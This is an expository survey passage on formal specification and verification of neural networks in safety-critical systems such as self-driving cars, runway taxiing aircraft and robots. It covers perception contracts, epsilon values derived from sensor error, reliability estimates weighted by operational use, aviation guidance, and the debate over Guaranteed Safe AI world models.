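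The cersyve benchmark in the 2025 competition brings such requirements into ordinary network verification. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, its proposers combined the controller, a model of the system's motion and a second network that marks states as safe into one network. The verifier has to prove that no state marked as safe breaks the safety limits and that the controller always takes the system from one marked state to another. The proof has to cover the whole range of states, without example inputs or an epsilon. If both properties hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays within its limits for as long as it moves as the model predicts.

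## Can the requirement be placed on the whole system?

Engineers could write the rule for the car in the crosswind because the network's inputs were distances in metres. A network connected to a camera receives pixels, and nobody can write a formula over pixels for "a pedestrian is present".

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest that the perception network may not need an exact specification of its own if engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole system around it. For example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement concerns physical distance, and it applies whatever the networks inside the car compute.

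In their account, verification starts from three things:

- S, a model of the system, such as the car with its camera, networks and brakes
- E, a model of the environment, such as the road, the weather and other traffic
- Φ (phi), the property that S must have when it operates in E

The verifier determines whether the system S satisfies the requirement Φ in the environment E. If S can violate Φ, the verifier typically returns a sequence of events that leads to a violation. Local robustness fits the same scheme, where S is the network alone, Φ requires that the label not change, and the norm ball is the only description of E.

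### From a stopping distance to a limit on perception

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and must stop at least 5 metres short of any obstacle. It covers 10 metres before the brakes engage and another 40 while braking. The controller starts braking when the network estimates that the obstacle is 60 metres away. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so the true distance at that moment must be at least 55 metres, and the network may overestimate by at most 5 metres. When the obstacle is 200 metres away, the network could overestimate by 100 metres without harm.

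The requirement on the network now follows from the requirement on the car, and the limit comes from the brakes instead of someone's choice of epsilon. But the calculation assumes that obstacles stand still and are visible from 60 metres away. If E allows a pedestrian to step out 10 metres ahead, no car can meet the requirement at this speed, and the verifier will report a violation that the network didn't cause. Excluding this case from E avoids that violation, but then the proof doesn't cover it.

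Engineers who verify ordinary software often let E include more behaviour than is possible, so that the proof covers every possible case. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect this to produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. It may be impossible even to list the variables that E should contain. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, uses a similar scheme and asks how anyone can trust a description of unseen data when the people who write it may rely on the same assumptions as the network's builders. As one remedy, Wing suggests checking the description separately with statistical tools.

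Seshia's team proposes introspective environment modelling, in which engineers look for assumptions about E that are enough to guarantee Φ and that the system can check while it runs. In the braking example, one such assumption is that nothing enters the road within 55 metres of the car. A car with a suitable sensor could monitor this and slow down whenever the assumption failed. Ideally the assumptions restrict the environment as little as possible, but a less restrictive assumption may be too hard to monitor or to explain to a driver. By 2017, the team had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

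### Searching scenes instead of pixels

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit that tests whole systems in a simulator. An engineer describes a family of scenes in the Scenic language, giving a range or a probability for features such as the position of each car. The simulator turns each scene into camera images and runs the system, and a monitor scores how close the run came to violating Φ. The toolkit can use these scores to choose the next scene.

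In one test, a self-driving car had to change lanes to get round a broken-down car and some traffic cones. VerifAI could vary the objects' positions and orientations, the moving car's speed and reaction time, and the broken-down car's colour. It found that the network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the cars collided. A norm ball of the usual size around the original picture would not contain a picture of the repainted car.

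*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

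Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The team also started runs up to 8 metres from the centreline and allowed the aircraft 10 seconds to get within the limit. They varied six features: the aircraft's position (two numbers), its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. In over 4,000 simulated runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

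When the team replaced the network's estimates with the true values, the failed runs all succeeded, so the network's errors had caused the failures. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, at an intersection with another runway, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow fell across the picture. Switching off shadows in the simulator removed the erratic afternoon results. After the network was retrained on images from this wider range of scenes, one version met the requirement in 83% of runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 0.6%, but that version still failed at the intersection.

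### A proof about every generated image

Simulation can find failures but can't rule them out. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) set out to prove that a similar system keeps an aircraft on the runway. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.) Their network receives a grey image of only 8 by 16 pixels from a small aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second.

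The state has two variables, the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. The network estimates both, and the controller sets the steering angle φ to −0.74 × p − 0.44 × θ, using the estimates. The aircraft then moves according to

next p = p + v × Δt × sin θ

next θ = θ + (v/L) × Δt × tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the 5 metres between the front and back wheels.

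These equations describe the aircraft but not what its camera will show. The team handled the images in four steps.

1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known p and θ. They used these to train a generator that turns p, θ and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers account for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.
2. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has 4 inputs instead of 128.
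3. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells, 128 for p times 128 for θ. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network could produce.
4. They used the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The runway extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. The team proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft with an initial heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, many of which probably have no time to turn.

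The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others. The training images came from 200 metres of one runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. Both were among the conditions that caused TaxiNet to fail.

Katz's team also had to simplify. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original images were 200 by 360 pixels and in colour, and that a smaller network imitated the first generator to make the analysis easier. The team also excluded extreme values of the two extra numbers because these often produced flawed images.

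To estimate what the generator misses, the team measured the straight-line pixel distance from each training image to the nearest image it can produce. For the generator they used, the worst-matched training image differed from its nearest generated image only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. But a small pixel distance doesn't guarantee that two images show the same content, and the measurement can't detect conditions that are missing from the training images.

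### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Another approach leaves images out of the model of the system. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced TaxiNet's camera and network with a table of how often the network is wrong. To build the table, they ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and sorted its answers into five bands for position and three for heading. The results for heading were as follows.

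| True heading | Network reports left | Network reports straight | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The requirement was that the aircraft never get more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. The published model is small enough to follow by hand. If the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight, there is a 27% chance that the controller needlessly turns right. The aircraft is then to the right of the centreline and pointing right, and there is a 3.7% chance that the controller turns right again. In the model, that second turn exceeds the 35-degree limit, so this path alone gives about a 1% chance of a violation within two steps. The program PRISM adds up all such paths, and one calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

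The model is pessimistic in one respect because it puts an aircraft pointing 12 degrees to the right in the same band as one at 34 degrees, and counts a further right turn as a violation for both. It is also optimistic because it treats the errors at each step as independent. A shadow could mislead the network in consecutive frames, which would make two wrong turns in a row much more likely than the product of the error probabilities. The team also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions do not change over time.

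They reduced the chance of a violation by checking the network's internal values, rejecting suspicious images and taking new ones. About 82% of the images passed the check, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. They note that a test of local robustness could serve as this check if it ran fast enough. A norm ball would then be one safeguard within the system rather than the requirement itself.

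### Which errors can the system tolerate?

Several of the same researchers worked in the opposite direction. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), they assume nothing about the network's accuracy and calculate which answers would keep the aircraft safe. This is close to introspective modelling, except that the assumptions are about the network and camera instead of the outside world.

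For example, suppose the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right. The specification allows the network to report this correctly, or to report that the aircraft is in the middle and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight. All three answers make the controller turn left, which is the correct turn. The specification tolerates errors that don't matter and does not require choosing an epsilon.

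A running system has no access to its true position, so the team also derived a rule that a monitor can check using only the sequence of the network's estimates. The rule guarantees safety only if the aircraft moves as the model predicts. In the model, the aircraft starts centred and straight, and steering straight ahead keeps it there. A broken network that always reported "centred and straight" would therefore never violate the rule, even if a crosswind pushed the real aircraft off the taxiway.

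A perception contract sets out the tolerable errors as a function of the physical state. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the perception system may return. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- Conformance: in every environment considered, the actual estimate at x lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the whole system meets its requirement even if the estimate is the worst one in M(x).

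The contract must be strict enough to prevent a crash but loose enough that the real network satisfies it. In the braking example, the contract allows every estimate up to 60 metres when the true distance is 55 metres. Early work of this kind, such as *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), studied cars that use a camera to stay in their lane.

Li's team applied contracts to an aircraft landing by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The aircraft has to stay within a series of shrinking boxes. The researchers fitted a contract to 40,000 simulated readings under varying brightness and sun angles, calculated everywhere the aircraft could go, and removed lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor. After 12 rounds, they had a set of conditions under which the aircraft lands safely with any perception system that keeps to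 the contract. All 30 simulated landings in these conditions succeeded, while 8 of 10 in the removed conditions failed. Sun glare was one of the problems, even when the overall brightness was close to normal.

The landing proof requires every reading to conform, but only 92.4% of the sampled readings did. In the 30 successful landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 readings conformed, and an average of 14 per landing did not. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why these landings succeeded. Li and colleagues caution that the contract is only meaningful if conditions in use resemble those they sampled.

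Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use contracts in reverse while a car is driving. Given an estimate, their method works out which true states could have produced it and acts on the most dangerous one. They tested it in 45 simulated scenarios in which a car following another had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to true states that fell outside the set their method had learned from data.

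### A small verified module on a large model

The large pretrained models that now control some robots are far too big for today's verifiers. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a design called FEARL that avoids this problem by splitting the controller in two. A large model reads the camera images and the instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances, and chooses the action.

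The verifier analyses only the small network. A typical rule forbids certain actions when the sensors show a nearby obstacle, and it must hold for every possible list from the large model. If the proof succeeds, the large model can misread the scene or the instruction without causing a forbidden action.

Across four simulated set-ups, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the small network's possible inputs. The certificates are statistical, giving 99.99% confidence that the network breaks a rule on at most 0.5% of the certified inputs. For the uncertified inputs, a separate program checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones.

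With this program, or shield, the simulated robots had no violations, but their success rate sometimes fell. For a robot using the off-the-shelf model SmolVLA, it fell from 80.1% to 68.2%, even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of actions. In 18 runs with a physical robot, the shield reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 27.8% to zero, and the success rate stayed at 61.1%.

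The certified share counts all possible inputs equally, so it doesn't measure how often the robot will need the shield. Each rule also concerns a single action, and as with the ACAS Xu networks, following such rules does not guarantee a safe encounter. The proof also relies on the sensors to detect obstacles. The simulated indoor robot has 11 laser beams covering 180 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 30 centimetres apart at a distance of 1 metre, so a table leg could go undetected between them.

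Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications cover only what the safety sensors can measure. They give the example that their specifications cannot express the requirement that a robot should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Stating this requirement would again require defining a glass in terms of pixels.

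## When is a norm ball the right requirement?

A laser range finder measures distance in metres, and engineers can test how far off its readings may be. If a network takes such readings as input, the sensor's maximum error gives a value for epsilon. The norm ball around a reading then contains every distance that could be the true one.

### A radius from a sensor

Suppose a sensor measures distance to within 0.5 metres, and the network's input is the measured distance divided by 100 metres. A reading of 40 metres becomes 0.40. The true distance is between 39.5 and 40.5 metres, which is 0.395 to 0.405 on the network's scale, so the radius epsilon is 0.005. A certificate at 0.40 for this radius proves that the network would have given the same answer for the exact distance, so the sensor's error did not affect the answer.

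This avoids several of the problems with photographs. Every value in the ball is a distance that could occur, so a counterexample describes a real situation. Coverage is also easy, since 100 such balls cover every distance from 0 to 100 metres.

The right radius depends on the sensor. A speed error of up to 0.2 metres per second, divided by the scale of 20 metres per second, gives a radius of 0.01. Using 0.01 for both inputs would require the network to tolerate a range error of 1 metre, which the range sensor never makes. A box with separate limits for each input is more accurate and just as easy to verify. The sensor also determines the norm. If a satellite receiver locates a vehicle to within 3 metres in any direction, the possible positions form a disc, which is an l2 ball.

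Rounding also produces a norm ball. A camera that stores brightness in 256 levels can change each pixel by up to half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the possible originals form an l-infinity ball of that radius. Le and Cao give sensor noise as a reason to verify local robustness, but they chose their radii so that the certified share would range from high to low.

Many controllers receive an estimate of position or speed that other software computes from several sensors. The same reasoning applies if engineers can bound the estimate's error, which is hard when the estimate comes from a camera. For example, a fixed ball that contained TaxiNet's heading errors would be too large to be useful, and a perception contract suits the problem better.

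### Biased and correlated errors

The example assumes that 0.5 metres is a limit on the total error. Suppose instead that the sensor always reads 0.3 metres too far, on top of a random error of up to 0.5 metres either way. When it reads 40 metres, the true distance is between 39.2 and 40.2 metres. The ball of radius 0.005 around 0.40 leaves out the distances from 39.2 to 39.5 metres, where an obstacle is closer than any distance the certificate covers. If engineers know the bias, they can subtract it from each reading and keep epsilon at 0.005. Otherwise, they need to raise it to 0.008.

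The limit may also hold for only 95% of readings. If a robot has 11 laser beams and their errors are independent, all 11 errors are within the limit on 0.95^11, or 57%, of scans. If one cause, such as a change in temperature, shifts all the readings equally, all 11 are within the limit on 95% of scans.

If errors are shared, so that all 11 readings rise or fall together, the possible inputs form a line segment. The l-infinity ball contains that segment, so a certificate for the ball is still valid, but the ball also contains cases in which one beam reads 0.5 metres too far and its neighbour 0.5 metres too near. A network that finds steps in the floor by comparing neighbouring beams might fail verification because of a difference that never occurs. A specification with one parameter for the shared error, like the angle in a rotation, would exclude such cases.

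Correlation over time matters if the software averages readings. Averaging 25 readings reduces the typical error to a fifth if their errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce a bias that affects all 25. An engineer who reduces epsilon from 0.005 to 0.001 because of the averaging is therefore assuming that the errors are independent.

### Is local robustness a necessary condition?

Local robustness could be necessary for safety, even though it is not sufficient. Suppose every input in a ball has the same true label. A network that labels them all correctly gives them all the same label, so it is locally robust. If a verifier finds two inputs in the ball that the network labels differently, the network must be wrong about at least one of them, even if nobody knows which.

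The argument fails if the ball contains an input with a different true label, because a locally robust network will then produce an invariance adversarial example. This can happen even if the radius is measured perfectly. Suppose a car must brake whenever an obstacle is 60 metres away or less, and its sensor, which is accurate to within 0.5 metres, reads 60.3 metres. The true distance is between 59.8 and 60.8 metres, so the right answer changes inside the ball. Engineers should instead require the network to brake at every reading up to 60.5 metres, which includes the sensor error as a safety margin.

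Even where the argument holds, a network needs local robustness only if it must be right about every input in the ball, including those that never occur. For a photograph with 3,072 numbers, the only counterexamples may be patterns that camera noise would almost never produce. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) warns that testers are likely to waste effort on such cases if they ignore how people will use the system. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that every practical application accepts some risk, so it is enough to show that the probability of an error is below a set limit. That reasoning works for random noise but not for an attacker, who can choose the rare pattern.

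### Weighting regions by how often they occur

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) considers an absolute guarantee infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. It proposes statistical guarantees instead, such as 99% confidence that a network is wrong about at most one input in 1,000. These guarantees weight each input by its probability in use, and engineers call the distribution of these probabilities the operational profile.

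The proposal pairs the network with a monitor that compares its behaviour on each new input with recorded good and bad behaviour, and rejects inputs that resemble the bad. Bensalem's team left the derivation of the overall guarantee for future work. However, the reliability research they cite already shows how to combine local results into one estimate:

error rate = sum over all regions of (probability of the region × share of the region that the network gets wrong).

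*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works through an example based on a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a unit square, and the network sorts the points into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. The team divides the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004, so that each cell should have only one true label.
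2. They smooth out the collected points to estimate how often future inputs will fall in each cell.
3. Each cell takes its label from the labelled points inside it. If there are none, it takes the label that the network most often gives to random points in the cell. If the labelled points disagree, the whole cell counts as wrong.
4. They run the network on random points in each cell to estimate the share it gets wrong.
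5. They multiply each share by the cell's probability and add up the results.

The estimated error rate is 0.49%. Without the weights it would be 0.30%. The weights raise it because the network makes most of its errors near the border between the classes, where inputs are most common. The table includes two other artificial datasets from the same paper.

| Dataset | Error on test points | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate weighted by use |
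|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Zhao and colleagues take the low averages as a sign that the networks are robust. I think the gap between the first and last columns is a warning. If the test points represent real use, both columns estimate the same quantity, yet they differ by a factor of nearly ten for the sparse data and only 1.5 for the dense data. The third step may explain this difference. In a cell without labelled points, the network supplies the label used to judge it, so the cell counts as fully correct even if the network misclassifies all of it, and sparse data leave more such cells. The team acknowledges that the method needs another way to detect regions where the network does very badly.

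A certificate can replace the random tests in the fourth step. Dong's team notes that a proof usually covers only part of a cell, and that the rest can be counted as wrong to be cautious. In two dimensions, a ball with 90% of the cell's radius covers 81% of its area. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, it covers 0.9^784 of the volume, or about one part in 10^36, so practically the whole cell would count as wrong. Certificates can therefore contribute a lot to an estimate when the input is a few sensor readings, but almost nothing when it is an image, unless they cover whole cells. Dong's team relied on random sampling for images.

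They also based the size of the image regions on the distance between classes, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The experiments with relabelled digits showed that some balls of radius 0.3 contain images of other digits. This matters less here than for a certificate, because random sampling will almost never hit those images. A bigger problem is the assumption that all inputs in a region are equally likely, which at these sizes treats heavy static as a normal part of use.

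An error rate also needs a target. Dong's team derives one for an underwater vehicle by starting with accidents such as collisions and tracing which component failures could cause them. They then use a tolerable accident rate to work out a tolerable error rate for the network. How safe the whole vehicle should be is not settled, but one option is the rule in French railway law that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

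Bensalem's team adds that one average error rate is enough only if the network's errors are unrelated to failures elsewhere in the system. For example, if fog blinds the camera and the laser at once, engineers need the network's error rate on foggy inputs.

### What official guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leaves the choice of perturbations to the applicant. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* sets out objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Applicants should verify that a network stays stable under the input fluctuations they anticipate, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain (all the conditions the component is designed for). These objectives don't include a value for epsilon, so the applicant has to find out how much noise to expect.

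A separate objective covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial examples. EASA considers formal proofs promising here but says they still appear limited to local evaluations. Applicants must also repeat the stability and robustness checks on the converted version of the network that will run on the aircraft's hardware.

The paper is not binding, and EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

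ISO/IEC 24029-2 is an international standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The current edition covers stability and sensitivity, among other properties (ISO/IEC, 2023). According to a draft companion on statistical methods (ISO/IEC, 2025), any robustness assessment, including a formal one under 24029-2, needs a description of where people will use the system and which perturbations it is likely to meet. The draft also requires developers to set their own thresholds and justify them in writing.

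An applicant who copied 8/255 from the research literature would therefore have little evidence to give either body. That number could be acceptable if the applicant showed that it covers the noise of the camera in question.

### A fixed target for research

A research benchmark is meant for comparing verifiers, not for setting a safety requirement, so its epsilon doesn't have to match a real sensor. Verifiers are easier to compare if they all receive the same network, input, epsilon and time limit. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

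There is good evidence that the resulting tools are useful beyond norm balls. The annual competition has benchmarks for aviation rules and controllers as well as norm balls. According to Le and Cao, a verifier called α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It combines the straight-line bounds and the splitting from the first section's toy example, and runs much of the work on graphics processors.

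Methods developed for norm balls also work for these requirements because they start from a range for each input, and the arithmetic is the same whether that range comes from an arbitrary epsilon, a sensor or a rule about aircraft. Another general-purpose verifier, Marabou, handled the car in the crosswind, the stop-sign rule and the boxes around sentences.

It is harder to show that research on norm balls was necessary for this progress. In 2017, *Reluplex* already reported proofs that networks followed aviation rules, alongside proofs of local robustness. If the field had concentrated on such rules from the start, it might have produced equally good tools, though it would have had far fewer test problems.

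The benchmark is also better for comparing verifiers than training methods. Verifiers can all run on the same network, so the random training seed gives none of them an advantage. But two training methods produce different networks, so a fair comparison needs several seeds for each method.

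## Does this show that specifications need knowledge of the environment?

Most of the requirements that improved on the norm ball drew on facts from outside the network, such as how a car brakes or how an aircraft turns. It is tempting to conclude that every useful specification needs such facts. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can write a norm-ball specification without knowing where people will use the network.
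2. Norm-ball specifications miss requirements that matter in use.
3. The replacements that do better add facts about the world.
4. Therefore, useful specifications need facts about the world.

Premise 1 follows from the definition, which requires only an example, a norm and a number. An engineer who derives epsilon from a sensor's error uses outside knowledge, but the definition doesn't depend on it. Premise 2 is partly mathematical, since no sensible l-infinity ball can contain the line shifted by one pixel. How much such gaps matter in practice is an empirical question, and the evidence comes from cases such as phishing pages and traffic signs in the rain.

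Premise 3 is entirely empirical, and it has a partial exception. Geng's neural activation patterns, which use no outside facts, covered far more test digits than norm balls did, but they also repeat the network's own mistakes.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. The premises concern one property, which researchers tested mostly on image classifiers, and somebody might still find another property that works well and needs no outside facts. Tramèr's Lemma 4 makes finding one less likely for perception, because it rules out any easy general measure of "same content". There is a better argument for systems that act on the world, and it doesn't depend on norm-ball experiments.

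### Outputs and outcomes

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of safety-critical AI should supply a quantitative guarantee built from a safety specification, a verifier and a world model. The world model predicts how the system's outputs will affect its environment. Without a world model, they point out, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, but people often care about the relation between inputs and outcomes.

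The braking car from an earlier section starts to brake at an estimated 60 metres and needs 50 metres to stop on a dry road. If it needs 90 metres on a wet road, it hits the obstacle there even when the estimate is accurate, although its network and controller compute the same outputs from the same inputs as on the dry road. A condition on inputs and outputs alone is either true on both roads or false on both, so it cannot be equivalent to "the car stops in time".

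A condition on inputs and outputs can still guarantee the outcome. If the network may overestimate by up to 5 metres and the car must stop 5 metres short, braking when the estimate is 100 metres is safe on both roads. Whoever chose 100 metres had to know about the brakes and the rain, even though the rule doesn't mention them.

### From no model to every possible world

Dalrymple's team ranks world models by how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded.

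| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned source of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models they already trust |
| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
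| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels. In the proof that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway, people wrote the equations of motion, but a trained generator produced the camera images, so the image part of the model is close to Level 1.

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses a world model, but Level 0 leaves its assumptions unstated, whereas Level 5 makes none. A rule that software must refuse every login without the correct credentials can hold no matter who tries to log in. A rule against collisions can't reach Level 5, because the brakes fail in some possible worlds. Even a parked car would break the rule in worlds where another car drives into it.

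A norm-ball certificate holds in any environment because it is a theorem about the network's arithmetic. That is valuable only if the certified property rules out the harm, and keeping the same label within a ball usually doesn't.

### Specifications that mention no environment

Some specifications are useful in every setting, and a theorem about whole numbers can be stated without describing an environment. A sorting program must return exactly the items it received, in order. If its specification required only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, but noticing that mistake takes no knowledge of who will use the program. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from a company that verifies software for clients, gives memory safety as another example. The programming language Rust guarantees that programs written in its safe form will not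 cause memory errors, whether they run a pump or play music.

Neural networks provide an example too. Engineers often compress a network to fit it onto a smaller chip. If they prove that the compressed network gives the same output as the original for every input, any evidence they have about the original also applies to the compressed one. Such a proof is useful whatever the network is for, though it doesn't supply the evidence about the original.

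These examples show that the conclusion does not hold for all specifications. They differ from perception and control in where the requirement lies. Jackson (1997) argues in *The meaning of requirements* that the requirements for a computer system are usually conditions on the world around it, and works through an elevator example.

The requirement is that the lift stop at the right floor. The computer can't observe the lift's position directly. It can only read a sensor at each floor and switch the motor on and off, so the engineer needs two facts about the building:

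- On the way up, the sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor.
- After the motor switches off, the lift rises another 8 inches.

The specification for the computer is then to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, which stops the lift a quarter of an inch below the floor. Jackson expresses the general relation as

facts about the environment, specification ⊢ requirement,

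where ⊢ means that the requirement can be deduced from the two things on the left. A programmer can follow this specification without knowing anything about lifts, but the engineer who wrote it needed both measurements. If the lift rose another 20 inches instead of 8, the same program would still meet its specification, and the lift would stop almost a foot above the floor.

The sorting requirement is already about lists inside the computer, so it needs no outside facts to connect it to the program. For the lift, two measurements make the connection. For a camera, the missing facts would have to connect scenes to pixels, and nobody can write those down as a formula. Jackson also observes that engineers have built computers so that their formal descriptions are reliable. There is no doubt about whether someone pressed a particular key, but people can disagree about whether one car hit another.

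But a program that works only with digital data can still be hard to specify. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, the document format. The result neither matched what existing PDF readers do nor settled what they should do. Users tend to blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in a slightly different way. The difficulty comes from the files people produce and what they expect to happen, which are both part of the environment. Even so, a program that nobody can fully specify may have a useful specification that doesn't mention the environment, such as memory safety for a PDF reader.

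A specification therefore needs knowledge of the environment only when it states a requirement about something other than the computation itself. It then needs facts that connect that requirement to the computer's inputs and outputs.

### How much knowledge?

The narrower claim still leaves open how much someone has to know about the environment. Sometimes a few measured limits are enough. For example, a sensor's maximum error can set an epsilon, and the rule for the car in the crosswind needed only three such limits and one line of arithmetic about how the car moves.

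Many requirements need a model of a whole domain. Bak and Tran could not have found their collisions without equations for how two aircraft move, and the runway proof needed realistic images as well. This version of the claim is well supported where safety depends on a long series of decisions or the input comes from a camera.

The strongest version of this claim is that specifications need broad knowledge of the world. Dalrymple's team gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person and the situation, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. They add that "harm" is vague, and that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it.

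None of the verified systems described so far needed that breadth of knowledge, but all of them had narrow tasks. They therefore support the two more modest versions for narrow tasks, but can't show whether the strongest version is true for general-purpose systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also list valuable requirements that should need much less knowledge, such as that a DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens. Writing a list of forbidden pathogens takes biological knowledge, but it doesn't require defining harm.

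### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that adding a world model leaves the hardest part undone: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". A developer now has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, instead of showing that the system is safe. In the runway proof, showing that the aircraft stays on the runway now depends partly on showing that the generator can produce everything the camera will see. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

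Threat modelling requires a lot of knowledge about the environment, so this objection doesn't count against the claim that safety requirements need such knowledge. The dispute is over whether turning that knowledge into a formal model is worth the effort.

Andrew Dickson, another critic writing in 2024, doubts that anyone can model the physical world well enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to both critics, discusses Dickson's argument that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. A related worry is that nobody could fully measure the starting state of such a simulation.

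The reply is that a model of the environment can be vague as long as it contains nothing false. For example, to guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, we could check every protein it carries against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, we would not need to simulate the rest of the body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

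Suppose the engineer knows only that the lift rises between 7 and 9 inches after the motor switches off. It then stops between 1.25 inches below the floor and 0.75 inches above it, which is a looser guarantee but may still be acceptable. Imprecise knowledge is a much bigger problem in traffic, because of the false alarms that Seshia's team expected. For viruses, it isn't clear that biologists could carry out the proposed check. Hatfield-Dodds considers proofs about the safety of DNA far beyond current science, partly because so much human genetic material is still poorly understood.

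In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and asks for a demonstration. The reply accepts that the approach suits well-understood domains, such as electrical grids, and is not promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite these closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are needed. The complaint seems fair, since success with a power grid would be weak evidence that the approach would work for a system that talks to people.

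### Assumptions in the open

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the charge of moving the problem by noting that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. Testing, for example, assumes that the test conditions resemble the conditions in use. Writing a world model makes such assumptions explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. Anyone who reads that the runway images came from 200 metres of one runway can ask about other runways.

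The assumptions are easier to see at some levels of the model than at others. An expert can inspect an equation of motion, but can't read a trained generator to find out which images it will never produce. This reply is therefore stronger for Levels 3 and 4 than for Level 1.

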